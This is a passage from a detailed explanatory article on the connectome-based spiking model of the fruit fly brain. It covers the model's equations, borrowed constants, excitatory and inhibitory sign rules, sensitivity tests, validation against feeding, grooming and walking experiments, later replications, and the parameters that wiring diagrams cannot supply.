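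The post also does not specify whether Eon applied a synapse cutoff, or whether it used the original synapse detections or the updated set that FlyWire Codex adopted in 2025. Other researchers would need these details to rebuild the network in the video.

There is some evidence that the brain model behaves similarly on the newer release. Asis compared a network built from release 783 with 13 benchmark results from the 2024 paper. The network reproduced eight fully and three partly, and failed to reproduce two. These results don't isolate the effect of the release, because Asis had also applied the five-synapse cutoff and reversed the effect of 44 neurons in the smell pathway. Asis thinks the cutoff probably caused one of the failures by reducing the response to weak sugar signals.

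Asis also ran five of the benchmarks with the connections and transmitter signs that Shiu and colleagues had released, and the model passed four. On the fifth, the firing rate of one motor neuron fell by 5.2 Hz, more than the 2 Hz change Asis had allowed, although random variation between runs was about as large as the drop. The main feeding results therefore seem fairly robust, but five benchmarks are far fewer than the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested on release 630.

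### Why FlyWire suited a feeding fly

Before FlyWire, the largest wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain was the hemibrain, which has about 14 million synapses, roughly a quarter of FlyWire's total. The hemibrain covers most of the right side of the central brain, part of the left side and almost none of the optic lobes. According to Virtual Fly Brain, it includes 54% of the synapse-rich tissue in the central brain and about 36% of such tissue in the whole brain.

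For a simulation of feeding, the hemibrain's omissions matter more than its size, because it largely lacks the suboesophageal zone, where the feeding circuit lies. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that it does not contain the incoming branches of the taste neurons or of the touch-sensitive neurons that arrive in the same zone. A modeller using the hemibrain would have had no real taste neurons to stimulate and little of the circuit that leads to MN9. Grooming would also have been difficult to simulate, because touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae trigger it.

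Shiu and colleagues say they started with feeding partly because FlyWire contains both ends of the feeding circuit. Biologists had also studied the circuit closely in living flies, so the team had experimental results to compare with the model's.

Shiu and colleagues found that the taste neurons on the left were reconstructed more completely than those on the right, probably because neurons at the edge of the brain are hard to image and trace. They therefore stimulated only the left side in almost all their simulations. A virtual fly that tastes food on its right would depend on the less complete reconstruction.

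The other complete brain map available at the time came from a six-hour-old larva and has only 3,016 neurons. A larva has no legs or wings, so its brain would have been little use for simulating a fly that walks and grooms. By March 2026, researchers had also published maps of adult flies that include the nerve cord, but Eon built on a model that Shiu and colleagues had made and tested with FlyWire.

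## How the 2024 model turned wiring into firing neurons

FlyWire's table of connections is static, so to simulate activity, Shiu and colleagues needed a rule for how a neuron's voltage changes when spikes arrive. They used a leaky integrate-and-fire model with the same constants for all 127,400 neurons in release 630. The model neurons therefore differ only in which partners they have, how many synapses they share with each, and whether their output is excitatory or inhibitory.

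### Two equations and a threshold

Each model neuron has two quantities that change over time: its voltage, v, and a running total of recent input, g. Between spikes they follow these equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

When a neuron fires, g in each of its targets jumps, after a short delay, by the weight of the connection, w:

g becomes g + w, where w = number of synapses × sign × W_syn

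The symbols have these meanings:

- v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, in millivolts (mV);
- V_rest is the voltage to which the neuron returns without input, −52 mV;
- g is the input still acting on the neuron, also in millivolts;
- T is the membrane time constant, 20 milliseconds (ms), which sets how slowly the voltage follows the input;
- τ (tau) is the synaptic decay time, 5 ms, which sets how quickly the input fades;
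- the sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits;
- W_syn is the strength of a single synapse, 0.275 mV.

The voltage always moves toward a target of V_rest + g. With no input, g is zero and the voltage leaks back to rest, losing about 63% of its remaining distance every 20 ms. An incoming excitatory spike raises the target, but g fades four times faster than the voltage responds, so the target sinks back toward rest before the voltage has moved far.

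If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires. Its voltage returns to −52 mV, g drops to zero, and the voltage can't change for the next 2.2 ms. This refractory period limits a neuron to about 450 spikes per second. Resetting g also discards any input left over when the neuron fires, so a very strong excitatory connection often has little more effect than a moderately strong one.

Without input, no neuron in the model fires, because each starts 7 mV below its firing threshold and there is no background noise. For each experiment, Shiu and colleagues picked a group of neurons, such as the sugar-sensing ones, and made them fire at random times at a chosen average rate. They simulated one second of activity 30 times and averaged the results. Each simulated second took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

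Most of the model brain stays silent. When the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire at 200 Hz, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons fire. This makes it easier to trace a signal from taste to movement, because any neuron that fires does so as a result of the stimulus. But it also hides much of what inhibition does, because an inhibitory neuron can't quieten a target that is already silent, and silencing the inhibitory neuron can't make that target fire.

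### Which neurons excite and which inhibit

Shiu and colleagues set each neuron's sign using Eckstein and colleagues' transmitter predictions. They took the most likely transmitter at each of the neuron's sending sites. If it was GABA or glutamate at more than half of the sites, they made the neuron inhibitory. Otherwise they made it excitatory. Each neuron has the same sign at all its synapses.

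This vote pools GABA and glutamate, so it can give a different result from choosing the most common transmitter. Suppose 45% of a neuron's sites look like acetylcholine, 30% like GABA and 25% like glutamate. Acetylcholine is the most common, but the neuron counts as inhibitory by 55% to 45%.

Across FlyWire, about 55% of neurons appear to use acetylcholine, 24% glutamate and 14% GABA. The remaining 7% appear to use dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which often act as neuromodulators. Shiu and colleagues treated all the neurons in this last group as excitatory. No experiment supports doing so for the whole group, which contains close to 9,000 neurons, and the team says the model will represent them less well than the others.

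For an earlier fly brain model, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019), Huang, Wang and colleagues instead left out the output synapses of 2,770 probable modulatory neurons. They argued that these neurons act too slowly to matter much over milliseconds or seconds. However, because Shiu and colleagues counted dopamine and serotonin neurons as excitatory, their model happens to assign the correct sign to the Kenyon cells and sensory neurons that the transmitter program mislabels as one of those types.

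Shiu and colleagues made a riskier assumption about glutamate, which they treated as inhibitory throughout the brain. Experiments found that it inhibits neurons in the smell pathway, but it excites a fly's muscles. They say that nobody can yet predict, across a whole brain, which glutamate connections excite and which inhibit.

To see how much the model depended on treating glutamate as inhibitory, the team made it excitatory everywhere and repeated the simulations. Many predictions stayed the same, but bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and neither did a group of taste neurons named after their receptor, Ir94e. The model also began to predict feeding movements that flies don't make. In a separate experiment, the team had used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, and 92 of them did not make the flies lift the proboscis. The original model wrongly predicted a response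 for one of the 92, a false positive rate of 1%. With excitatory glutamate, the rate rose to 16%, or about 15 types.

The test is good evidence that inhibition is the better single rule for glutamate in the feeding circuit. It doesn't show that every glutamate neuron there inhibits all its targets, because the team switched them all at once. It is also weaker evidence for other circuits. Of the 613 neurons that responded in the model's taste experiments, only 17% appear to use glutamate, compared with 24% of neurons in the whole brain.

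### Where the constants came from

Shiu and colleagues took most of the constants from a model of a different circuit. In *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, Kakaria and de Bivort (2017) simulated 60 neurons in the part of the brain that tracks which way a fly is facing. They worked out the connections from light-microscope images because no suitable connectome existed. In living flies, a patch of activity moves around this circuit as the fly turns, and the model reproduced this activity.

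Kakaria and de Bivort call their values "generic". They cite Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 work on the membrane of the squid's giant nerve fibre, and add that the values are consistent with various recordings from flies. The constants in the 2024 model are therefore mostly round, plausible numbers for a fly neuron, and none comes from a survey of the neurons that the model simulates.

| Constant | Value | Origin |
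|---|---|---|
| Resting voltage, V_rest | −52 mV | The 2017 heading model, citing recordings from neurons in larvae and from clock neurons |
| Reset voltage after a spike | −52 mV | Credited to the heading model, which used −72 mV |
| Threshold | −45 mV | The heading model, citing recordings from clock neurons and neurons of the smell pathway |
| Membrane time constant, T | 20 ms | Capacitance of 2 µF/cm² × resistance of 10 kΩ cm², both from the heading model |
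| Synaptic decay, τ | 5 ms | A 2021 model of smell in fly larvae |
| Delay | 1.8 ms | Recordings from nerve–muscle junctions in larvae |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | Credited to the heading model and a 2021 paper on fly circuit software |
| Baseline firing | 0 Hz | Assumed |
| Strength of one synapse, W_syn | 0.275 mV | Fitted by Shiu and colleagues |

The clock neurons in the table help set the fly's daily rhythm. The smell neurons are projection neurons, which carry signals from the first smell centre deeper into the brain. Neither group belongs to the feeding circuit.

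The 2024 model uses a delay of 1.8 ms for every synapse in the brain of an adult female. Paul, Pauli and colleagues (2015) measured this delay in *Bruchpilot and Synaptotagmin collaborate to drive rapid glutamate release*, a study of how two proteins affect the timing of transmitter release. They stimulated nerves in male larvae and recorded at the junctions with two muscles of the body wall. At 13 normal junctions, the current in the muscle began an average of 1.8 ms after the peak of the nerve's spike, with a standard deviation of 0.3 ms. The larvae were at 18 °C, which probably made the synapses slower than they would be in a warmer fly.

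The membrane time constant is the membrane's capacitance, or how much charge it stores at a given voltage, multiplied by its resistance to charge leaking through it. The larger either quantity is, the more slowly the voltage changes. Kakaria and de Bivort gave each neuron a capacitance of 0.002 µF, a resistance of 10 million ohms and a surface area of 0.001 cm². Shiu and colleagues restated the capacitance and resistance for a unit area of membrane. The area cancels when the two are multiplied, so the time constant is 20 ms for a neuron of any size.

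The capacitance is probably too high. Huang and colleagues found values of 0.6 to 1.0 µF/cm² in earlier work on fly neurons, including the study of projection neurons that Kakaria and de Bivort cite, and used the middle of that range, 0.8. With the same resistance, a capacitance of 0.8 would shorten the time constant to 8 ms. But Huang and colleagues set their time constant to 16 ms after a wider review of published values. *Preserving Neural Function under Extreme Scaling* reports a direct measurement of 4.9 ms in a large visual neuron of the fruit fly.

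Two values in the methods don't quite match Kakaria and de Bivort's heading model, which is cited as a source for both. Shiu and colleagues cite it for a reset to −52 mV, but in that model the voltage falls to −72 mV at the end of a spike before rising back to rest. A neuron starting from −52 mV needs less input to fire again. For the refractory period, they cite the heading model together with Lazar, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Accelerating with FlyBrainLab the discovery of the functional logic*. The nearest figure in the heading model's description is the 2 ms length of a spike. The 0.2 ms difference hardly matters at the firing rates in these experiments.

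Some evidence supports borrowing constants in this way. Kakaria and de Bivort changed the strength of each class of synapse in turn and found that shifts of up to 50% seldom altered how their circuit behaved. Even a version whose neurons never spiked produced a passable patch of activity, although it was worse at choosing between two competing landmarks. They concluded that the behaviour came mostly from the layout of the connections. But their circuit had 60 neurons joined in a ring, a layout well suited to sustaining one patch of activity. A chain of neurons from the taste organs to a muscle may depend more on exactly how easily each neuron fires.

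The 2024 model also ignores neuron size, because it uses one set of constants for every cell. A large neuron has more membrane, so the same current usually changes its voltage less, but in the model a synapse has the same effect on a large neuron as on a small one. The effect is also the same whether a neuron receives signals from ten others or from 10,356, the most in the network according to Wang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues accounted for size by scaling each neuron's capacitance to its total length.

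### Fitting the strength of a synapse

Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, W_syn, which sets the strength of every synapse in the model, and they fitted it to the model's feeding response to sugar. They chose 0.275 mV because, at that value, sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 Hz drove MN9, whose firing represents feeding, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

A modeller can make almost any circuit give one desired output by adjusting enough numbers, but has far less room to do this with only one. Shiu and colleagues point out that another recent approach trains a network to perform a task, and that one such model of the fly's visual system has 734 free parameters. Their own model needs no training. Fitting its one free parameter sets roughly how strongly MN9 responds to sugar at 100 Hz, but can't determine which neurons carry the signal or make bitter taste suppress it.

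But "one free parameter" counts only what the team adjusted. The team also fixed the time constants, the delay and the signs for dopamine and serotonin, although these are uncertain too. In *State of Brain Emulation*, whose five authors include Shiu, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) warn that inferring a model's parameters from structure alone "leaves many degrees of freedom unconstrained". They propose using recordings of neural activity to address this.

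Fitting W_syn also compensates for the choice of borrowed voltages. Below the threshold, a neuron's response is proportional to its input, so multiplying both W_syn and the gap between rest and threshold by the same factor leaves every neuron firing at the same times. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they moved the model to Intel's chips, setting rest to 0 mV and the threshold to 7 mV.

Huang and colleagues, for example, put rest at −70 mV and the threshold at −45 mV, a gap of 25 mV. With these values, and the reset still equal to rest, Shiu and colleagues would have needed a W_syn of about 0.98 mV to get identical spikes. It therefore doesn't matter that −52 mV came from larvae and clock neurons. The 0.275 mV figure depends on the chosen gap and makes up, at least on average, for the synapses missing from the wiring diagram, so it is not an estimate of what a real synapse does.

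### How many synapses make a neuron fire

The equations are simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a neuron is at rest when one spike arrives through a connection of weight w. After t milliseconds, its voltage above rest is

v − V_rest = w × τ / (T − τ) × (e^(−t/T) − e^(−t/τ))

With T = 20 and τ = 5, the fraction τ / (T − τ) is one third. The first exponential describes the slow leak of the voltage and the second the quick fading of the input. The voltage peaks when

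t = T × τ / (T − τ) × ln(T/τ) = 6.67 × ln 4 ≈ 9.2 ms

The voltage peaks at about 0.157w above rest. For an excitatory connection of n synapses, w is 0.275n mV, so the peak is about 0.043n mV. A single synapse raises the voltage by less than a sixth of W_syn because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond. Shiu and colleagues nevertheless describe W_syn as the change in voltage that one synapse causes.

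A neuron needs about 162 excitatory synapses active at the same moment to cross the 7 mV gap (7 mV / 0.0433 mV per synapse). Few pairs of neurons share that many. Connections with at least five synapses have about 13 synapses on average, and one spike through an average connection raises the voltage by 0.56 mV, so 13 such partners would have to fire together to make the neuron fire.

Repeated spikes are much more effective, because each one arrives before the effect of the last has gone. If n synapses each pass on r spikes per second, the average of g is n × r × W_syn × τ, with τ in seconds, and the voltage settles around the same height above rest. At 100 Hz this comes to 0.1375n mV, so about 51 synapses are enough to bring the average voltage to the threshold, for example 13 from each of four partners.

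The average effect depends only on the number of synapses multiplied by the input's firing rate, so 102 synapses at 50 Hz have the same average effect as 51 at 100 Hz. With 102 synapses at 100 Hz, twice the minimum needed to make the neuron fire, it fires roughly 50 times a second.

The voltage fluctuates around its average because the modellers make the input neurons fire at random times. If all 51 synapses come from one partner, the voltage typically strays about 3 mV from the average. Even 35 synapses from one partner would make the neuron fire occasionally. If the 51 synapses come from 51 different partners, the fluctuations mostly cancel and the voltage strays by less than 0.5 mV. A neuron with one dominant partner can therefore respond to weaker input than a neuron whose partners each contribute a little.

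Inhibition follows the same formula with a minus sign, and it can push a model neuron's voltage below the biological range. The strongest inhibitory connection in Wang and colleagues' version of the network has a weight of −2,405 synapses. A single spike through it lowers the voltage by 2,405 × 0.0433, or about 104 mV. The target neuron would drop from its resting level of −52 mV to about −156 mV and take about 70 ms to climb back to within 7 mV of rest. If the sending neuron fired steadily at 100 Hz, the target's average voltage would settle about 330 mV below rest.

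In a real neuron, extra inhibition can hold the voltage down but can't push it lower without limit. When an inhibitory synapse opens channels in the membrane, ions flow through them until the voltage reaches a level called the reversal potential, where the net current stops. The current would reverse if the voltage fell below that level. Inhibitory reversal potentials usually lie near the resting voltage or a few tens of millivolts below it.

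Shiu and colleagues call g a conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through the open channels. In a true conductance model, each synapse's effect shrinks as the voltage nears the reversal potential. The 2024 model has no reversal potential, so each inhibitory spike subtracts the same amount however low the voltage already is. Huang and colleagues' conductance-based synapses don't have this problem.

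Excitation can't build without limit like this, because the neuron fires and resets when it reaches −45 mV. The strongest excitatory connection has 1,897 synapses, and one spike through it brings a resting target neuron to threshold in about 0.3 ms. The reset then erases the rest of the input.

Connections this strong are rare, but many smaller inhibitory inputs can add up in the same way. About 220 synapses firing steadily at 100 Hz would hold a neuron 30 mV below rest. The model may therefore exaggerate how completely a neuron shuts down under strong inhibition and how much excitation it needs to recover.

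### Changing the numbers

Shiu and colleagues tested how much their results depended on two of their choices. They raised and lowered W_syn by 30%, then made inhibition 50% stronger and 50% weaker relative to excitation. After each change, they repeated 164 predictions that they could compare with experiments on living flies. When they changed W_syn, they also adjusted the sensory input to compensate, for example by making the sugar-sensing neurons fire faster when synapses were weaker.

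| Version of the model | Predictions that match the original model's | Predictions that match experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 91% |
| W_syn 30% lower | 90.2% | 85% |
| W_syn 30% higher | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% weaker | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 96% | 89% |

Lowering W_syn by 30% raises the number of synapses that must act together to make a resting neuron fire from 162 to about 231, while raising it by 30% reduces the number to about 125. Yet the worst version gets only about ten fewer of the 164 predictions right. Its clear failure is that water-sensing neurons largely lose their ability to activate MN9. The route from water to feeding evidently has less strength to spare than the route from sugar, so a model fly's response to water depends more on getting W_syn right.

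The percentages slightly overstate how robust the model is. For more than half of the 164, the model correctly predicts that activating a type of neuron will not lift the proboscis. If a neuron has no strong route to MN9, almost any modest change to W_syn will leave that prediction the same. Because the test also adjusts sensory input to compensate, it doesn't show what happens if synapses become weaker while the sensory neurons keep firing as before.

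Shiu and colleagues did not vary the resting voltage or threshold, because changing the gap between them has the same effect as changing W_syn. This is true if and only if the reset voltage stays equal to the resting voltage. They also kept the membrane time constant, delay and refractory period fixed, reasoning that changing these mostly raises or lowers overall firing rates and that they were already testing a wide range of input rates.

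The equations only partly support this for the membrane time constant, T. Under steady input, the average voltage doesn't depend on T, so the neuron still needs about 51 synapses at 100 Hz to fire. But a neuron with a smaller T responds more sharply to spikes that arrive together. At 4.9 ms, the value measured in the large visual neuron, about 69 simultaneous synapses would make it fire, instead of 162. Changing T therefore alters how much the timing of spikes matters relative to their number, which a faster or slower sensory input can't reproduce. The effect is probably small for a long, steady taste of sugar and larger for brief signals.

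Because of these assumptions, Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. They prefer to compare conditions, such as sugar alone and sugar with bitter, over a range of input rates. Their tests give good reason to trust such comparisons even if every synapse in the brain is somewhat stronger or weaker than they assumed. But each test changed all the synapses of a kind by the same factor. The team did not test what happens when neurons differ from the model's constants in different directions, as real neurons probably do, with some firing more easily and others less.

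## How the 2024 model was tested against living flies

Shiu and colleagues compared the brain model with experiments on living flies for two circuits, one for feeding and one for grooming the antennae. Some of those experiments had already been done, and the team ran others to check new predictions.

### From sugar to the proboscis

The team made the model's sugar-sensing mouthpart neurons fire at 10 to 200 Hz and measured the response of MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. MN9 and three other proboscis motor neurons fired faster as the sugar input rose. Earlier experiments had found that MN9 and one of the other three, MN11, respond to sugar in living flies.

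MN9's response to sugar is weak evidence for the model, because the team had chosen W_syn to produce it. But that choice did not determine which side's MN9 would respond more. When the sugar neurons on one side fire, the model's MN9 fires faster on the opposite side than on the same side. This is consistent with the behaviour of living flies, which curve the proboscis toward food they taste with the legs on one side.

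The team also shuffled the connection weights at random, which kept the same mix of strong and weak connections but put them in the wrong places. With the sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz, MN9 fired in every simulation that used the real weights and in only 1 of 100 that used shuffled ones. The response therefore depends on FlyWire's actual wiring. However, shuffling also changes each neuron's total input, so this control can't show whether the exact partners matter or only the amount of input.

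A more demanding test is whether the signal travels through the right neurons. In 2022, Shiu and several co-authors had described ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis when activated. In the model, all ten types responded to sugar, and eight made MN9 fire when the team activated each type alone.

The model did less well at identifying which neurons the fly needs for a normal feeding response to sugar. Five of the ten types are necessary in living flies. The team counted a neuron as necessary in the model if silencing it cut MN9's firing by at least 20% at any of eight sugar input rates between 50 and 120 Hz. Three of the five met this standard, and silencing a fourth caused a smaller but statistically significant drop. Silencing usually had the most effect when the sugar input was weak, which suggests that a strong signal can reach MN9 by several routes.

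All ten types were already known to take part in feeding, so testing them can show whether the model misses neurons that matter, but not whether it wrongly includes others. To test for that second error, the team needed neurons picked without regard to their role in feeding.

### Activating 106 cell types with light

Biologists had already bred flies in which they could target 138 cell types in the suboesophageal zone, the region that contains the feeding circuit. Shiu and colleagues found 106 of these types in FlyWire. For each one, they bred flies whose neurons of that type carried a light-sensitive channel, then shone red light on ten flies and watched for proboscis movement. The observers did not know which type they were activating. If any fly responded, the team repeated the test on a new batch and checked specifically whether the flies lifted the rostrum, the segment that MN9 controls.

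In the simulation, the team activated the same cell types at 50 Hz and predicted a response if MN9 fired at all.

| | Flies lifted the rostrum | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a response | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no response | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95%. But most of these neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no" every time would be correct for 92 types, or 87%. The model's success is clearer from the 14 types that did produce a response. It identified 10 of them with one false positive, whereas picking 11 types at random would find one or two on average.

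The result also depends on how strongly the team activated the simulated neurons. At 200 Hz, the model produced five more false alarms, which would lower its accuracy to about 91% if nothing else changed. At 10 Hz, it predicted a response for only six types. Because the light doesn't make real neurons fire at a known rate, no single simulated rate is the correct comparison. The screen therefore tests whether a neuron has a working route to MN9, but gives little information about how strongly MN9 responds.

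### Bitter, Ir94e and water

Bitter substances stop a fly from extending its proboscis. In the model, activating bitter-sensing neurons during a sugar signal reduced the firing of the motor neurons MN9 and MN6. The inhibition acted on the neurons just before them in the circuit, where the team had already observed it in living flies.

The Ir94e test was more impressive because the answer was not known in advance. Ir94e neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it. The model instead predicted that they would inhibit feeding, but too weakly to block the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate these neurons while offering flies sugar water. With a weak solution (50 millimolar), activating either Ir94e or bitter neurons reduced proboscis extension. With a solution 20 times stronger,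 activating bitter neurons still blocked feeding, but activating Ir94e neurons did not. The model had correctly predicted that Ir94e neurons inhibit feeding and do so more weakly than bitter neurons, although this prediction depends on treating glutamate as inhibitory.

The model predicted that the water pathway largely overlaps with the sugar pathway. When the team adjusted each input to make MN9 fire at 40 Hz, sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, with 250 in common. Sugar shared only two neurons with bitter.

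The team tested the water pathway by silencing 11 cell types in thirsty flies:

- The model predicted that six were necessary for the response to water, and silencing five of them did reduce it.
- It predicted that the other five were not necessary, and this was true of four.

Imaging also showed that two other cell types, Fudog and Zorro, respond to water, as the model predicted. The model also predicted that sugar and water signals would reinforce each other, so the team tested whether flies use their sugar-sensing neurons when they drink plain water. Silencing those neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water. Earlier studies had not found that sugar-sensing neurons play a role in this response.

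### Grooming the antennae

Grooming was a useful second test because the team had tuned W_syn on feeding and did not adjust it again. Earlier experiments had traced the grooming signal from the touch-sensitive neurons of Johnston's organ, in the antennae, through two types of brain neuron, aBN1 and aBN2, to two descending neurons, aDN1 and aDN2.

When Shiu and colleagues activated 147 of the touch-sensitive neurons in the model, all four types responded. They then activated the 300 most responsive neurons one at a time. Apart from aDN1 itself, only four could make aDN1 fire. These were aBN1, aDN2 and two others with a very weak effect. The researchers had therefore used the model to find important parts of a known circuit among several hundred candidates.

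The model also made a new prediction about two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F. Both connect directly to aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively, so synapse counts alone suggest that both should activate it. In the simulation, only JO-CE did so strongly. The team activated each group with light in living flies while imaging aBN1, and found the same difference. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three lets JO-F activate it. This inhibition could explain JO-F's weak effect, but nobody had tested that in flies when the paper appeared.

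These tests show that the model can select a command to groom, but not that it can produce the leg movements, because FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord.

### What the 91%, 84% and 95% figures measure

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% matched the results in flies. This fell to 84% without the light-activation screen, in which most of the correct answers were "no". If the screen supplied 106 of the predictions, these percentages fit 150 correct out of 164 overall and 49 out of 58 without the screen. The 84% better reflects how the model performs on questions about how the circuits work.

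That figure comes from circuits that biologists knew unusually well. The neuroscientist John Tuthill said in *Connectomics 2.0*, a 2025 article in The Transmitter about such simulations, that most published models had so far predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained. The Ir94e and JO-F results are exceptions, but they are a small part of the 164.

Andregg credited the uploaded fly with "91% behavior accuracy," but that figure evidently comes from this overall total, which is for the brain model alone. The total also covers more than behavior, because some of the predictions were about whether a neuron responds to a taste or a touch.

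In the announcement reprinted by Human Progress, Wissner-Gross wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The 2024 paper doesn't report 95% as its accuracy against living flies. The most likely source is the screen, where 101 of 106 answers (95%) were correct and the outcome was a movement, but this is an inference. The paper does use 95% for how often altered versions of the model agreed with the original, but that doesn't compare the model with flies. Wissner-Gross was correct to apply the figure to the 2024 model, since he went on to call it "disembodied".

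Neither number measures how accurate the virtual fly in Eon's video is, and Eon's technical post gives no such figure. To produce one, Eon would have to compare the virtual fly's movements with those of real flies in the same situations, but the field has no standard way to do this. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, call for tests that cover embodied behaviour and responses to controlled interventions as well as neural activity. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation research, argues that researchers need to compare activity inside the brain model with known biological patterns, as well as check the output of Eon's loop.

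### Why the model failed on Phantom and Usnea

Activating a cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but activating it in the model has no effect on MN9. Phantom appears to be inhibitory, and it connects strongly to Scapula, another apparently inhibitory type. Scapula connects to Roundup, which excites MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Scapula normally inhibits Roundup in a living fly, so Roundup can fire when Phantom silences Scapula.

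This cannot happen in the model because Scapula isn't already firing, so Phantom has nothing to stop. The team had not confirmed this explanation by recording from these neurons, but the problem follows from the model's design and would affect any behaviour that begins with the release of inhibition. Tentacular, another apparently inhibitory neuron type, was also among the failures in the screen.

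Several of the model's errors involve a single cell type, Usnea, and have a different cause. Activating Usnea makes living flies extend the proboscis, and silencing it reduces their response to both sugar and water, but the model predicted none of these effects. It also predicted that Usnea would respond to both sugar and water, when in flies it responds only to water.

Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. To test this, they reduced the activity of *amontillado* only in Usnea neurons. Cells need this gene to process neuropeptides. The flies then behaved as if the team had silenced Usnea. This is good evidence that Usnea's function depends on neuropeptides, although the experiment did not identify which one or where it acts. Usnea also connects directly to the sugar and water sensors, so it may adjust their sensitivity.

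### Walking and stopping

*Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila* (Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) used the same brain model to study how flies stop walking. This extended the model's use beyond feeding and grooming, but it was not an independent test because six people worked on both papers.

The team had found two types of inhibitory neuron, Foxglove and Bluebell, that make flies stop. They activated each type together with P9, a neuron that makes flies walk forward and turn. Foxglove stopped the forward movement but left the flies pivoting on the spot, while Bluebell mostly stopped both walking and turning.

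A possible explanation came from the model. P9 excites several other descending neurons, and Bluebell inhibited most of them, while Foxglove inhibited only oDN1. In a similar simulation with another walking neuron, Foxglove strongly inhibited a descending neuron called BDN2, but Bluebell did not. Sapkal and colleagues then bred flies in which they could control oDN1 and BDN2. Activating either one made the flies walk, even after decapitation. Silencing BDN2 slowed flies that were walking on their own, but silencing oDN1 did not. Eon later used oDN1 to set its virtual fly's forward speed, although these results suggest that BDN2 matters more in ordinary walking.

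The model also correctly predicted that sugar would activate Foxglove strongly and Bluebell weakly. When the team silenced Foxglove, hungry flies no longer preferred to stay on a sugary surface. In living flies, Foxglove responded more strongly to sugar after starvation. The model cannot reproduce this because it does not simulate hunger.

A third type, Brake, showed the limits of a model without a nerve cord. Brake neurons stop all walking in living flies, but in one simulation they only weakly inhibited BDN2. The team found that Brake neurons also act inside the nerve cord, where they stiffen the leg joints, and that they could still stop a decapitated fly from walking backward.

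### Later tests by other researchers

Asis's reruns on release 783 reproduced most of the feeding results. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They applied the 2024 model's settings, unchanged, to a wiring diagram of another female fly's brain and nerve cord, and wrote down in advance what would count as success.

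Sugar still activated MN9, but MN9 fired at only 1.9 Hz when the sugar neurons fired at 200 Hz, and not at all when they fired at 100 Hz or less. Bitter and Ir94e neurons suppressed this response, as in the original model, but water alone had no effect. The team's control was stricter than the shuffling in the 2024 paper, because it changed each neuron's partners while keeping its number of connections and their signs. MN9 never fired in response to sugar in the rewired network, so the response depends on which neurons are connected to each other.

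The weak response probably comes at least partly from W_syn, the strength the model gives each synapse. Shiu and colleagues tuned it to FlyWire, which has about 390 synapses per neuron. The newer network has about 210, so the same strength may be too low for it. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways covering taste, escape, steering, walking and grooming, and seven met every criterion.

The team also tried giving every neuron some background activity. With random input at 2 Hz, inhibition became visible. Activating the steering neuron DNa02 reduced activity in the leg motor neurons on its own side, as experiments on living flies suggest it should, although the effect narrowly missed the team's threshold. But the same background activity reduced MN9's response to sugar to 0.35 Hz, too small to pass the test. Using background activity to fix failures like Phantom would therefore probably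 mean retuning the rest of the model.

The most serious problems were in how the model handled smell. In living flies, an odour activates about 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, and different odours activate different sets. In Minnick and colleagues' network, each of two test odours activated 68% of these cells, and most of the cells kept firing after the odour had gone. Asis also found that, in the FlyWire version, eight simulated odours produced almost identical activity in the neurons that carry smell signals to the mushroom body, with an average overlap of 96% between pairs of odours.

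Both studies traced the problem to excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, the fly's first smell centre. Asis notes that in living flies some of the excitation there passes through gap junctions, which the model lacks. In each study, odours looked distinct only after a manual correction. Minnick and colleagues cut the output of the excitatory neurons to 15% of its original strength. Asis made 44 of these neurons inhibitory, then multiplied the strength of the connections into the Kenyon cells by eight because too few Kenyon cells were responding. The settings that work for feeding and grooming therefore can't be used for smell without changes.

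## What the wiring diagram leaves unspecified

Electron-microscope images do not record how strongly one neuron acts on another or how easily a neuron fires, so FlyWire could not supply the values that Asis and Minnick and colleagues had to correct by hand. The table lists the main quantities a brain simulation needs and what the images provide for each.

| Quantity | What the images show | What the 2024 model uses | What would measure it |
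|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of a synapse | Number and position of synapses | One strength for all | Recording a neuron's voltage while triggering single spikes in a partner |
| Receptors | Almost nothing | One sign per neuron, based on its transmitter | Gene activity in each cell type, or antibodies that mark receptors |
| Threshold, resistance and ion channels | Nothing about channels | One set of constants for all neurons | Electrode recordings from each cell type |
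| Signalling without spikes | Not whether a neuron spikes | Every neuron spikes | Voltage recordings |
| Gap junctions | Too small to identify | None | Antibodies for junction proteins, with recordings from both cells |
| Baseline firing | Nothing | 0 Hz | Recordings from awake flies at rest |
| Neuromodulators | A prediction for three of them, and none for neuropeptides | Three act as ordinary excitation; neuropeptides do nothing | Gene activity, and fluorescent sensors for each chemical |
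| Cell shape | The full shape of each traced neuron | Every neuron is a single point | Recordings to calibrate a model of the shape |
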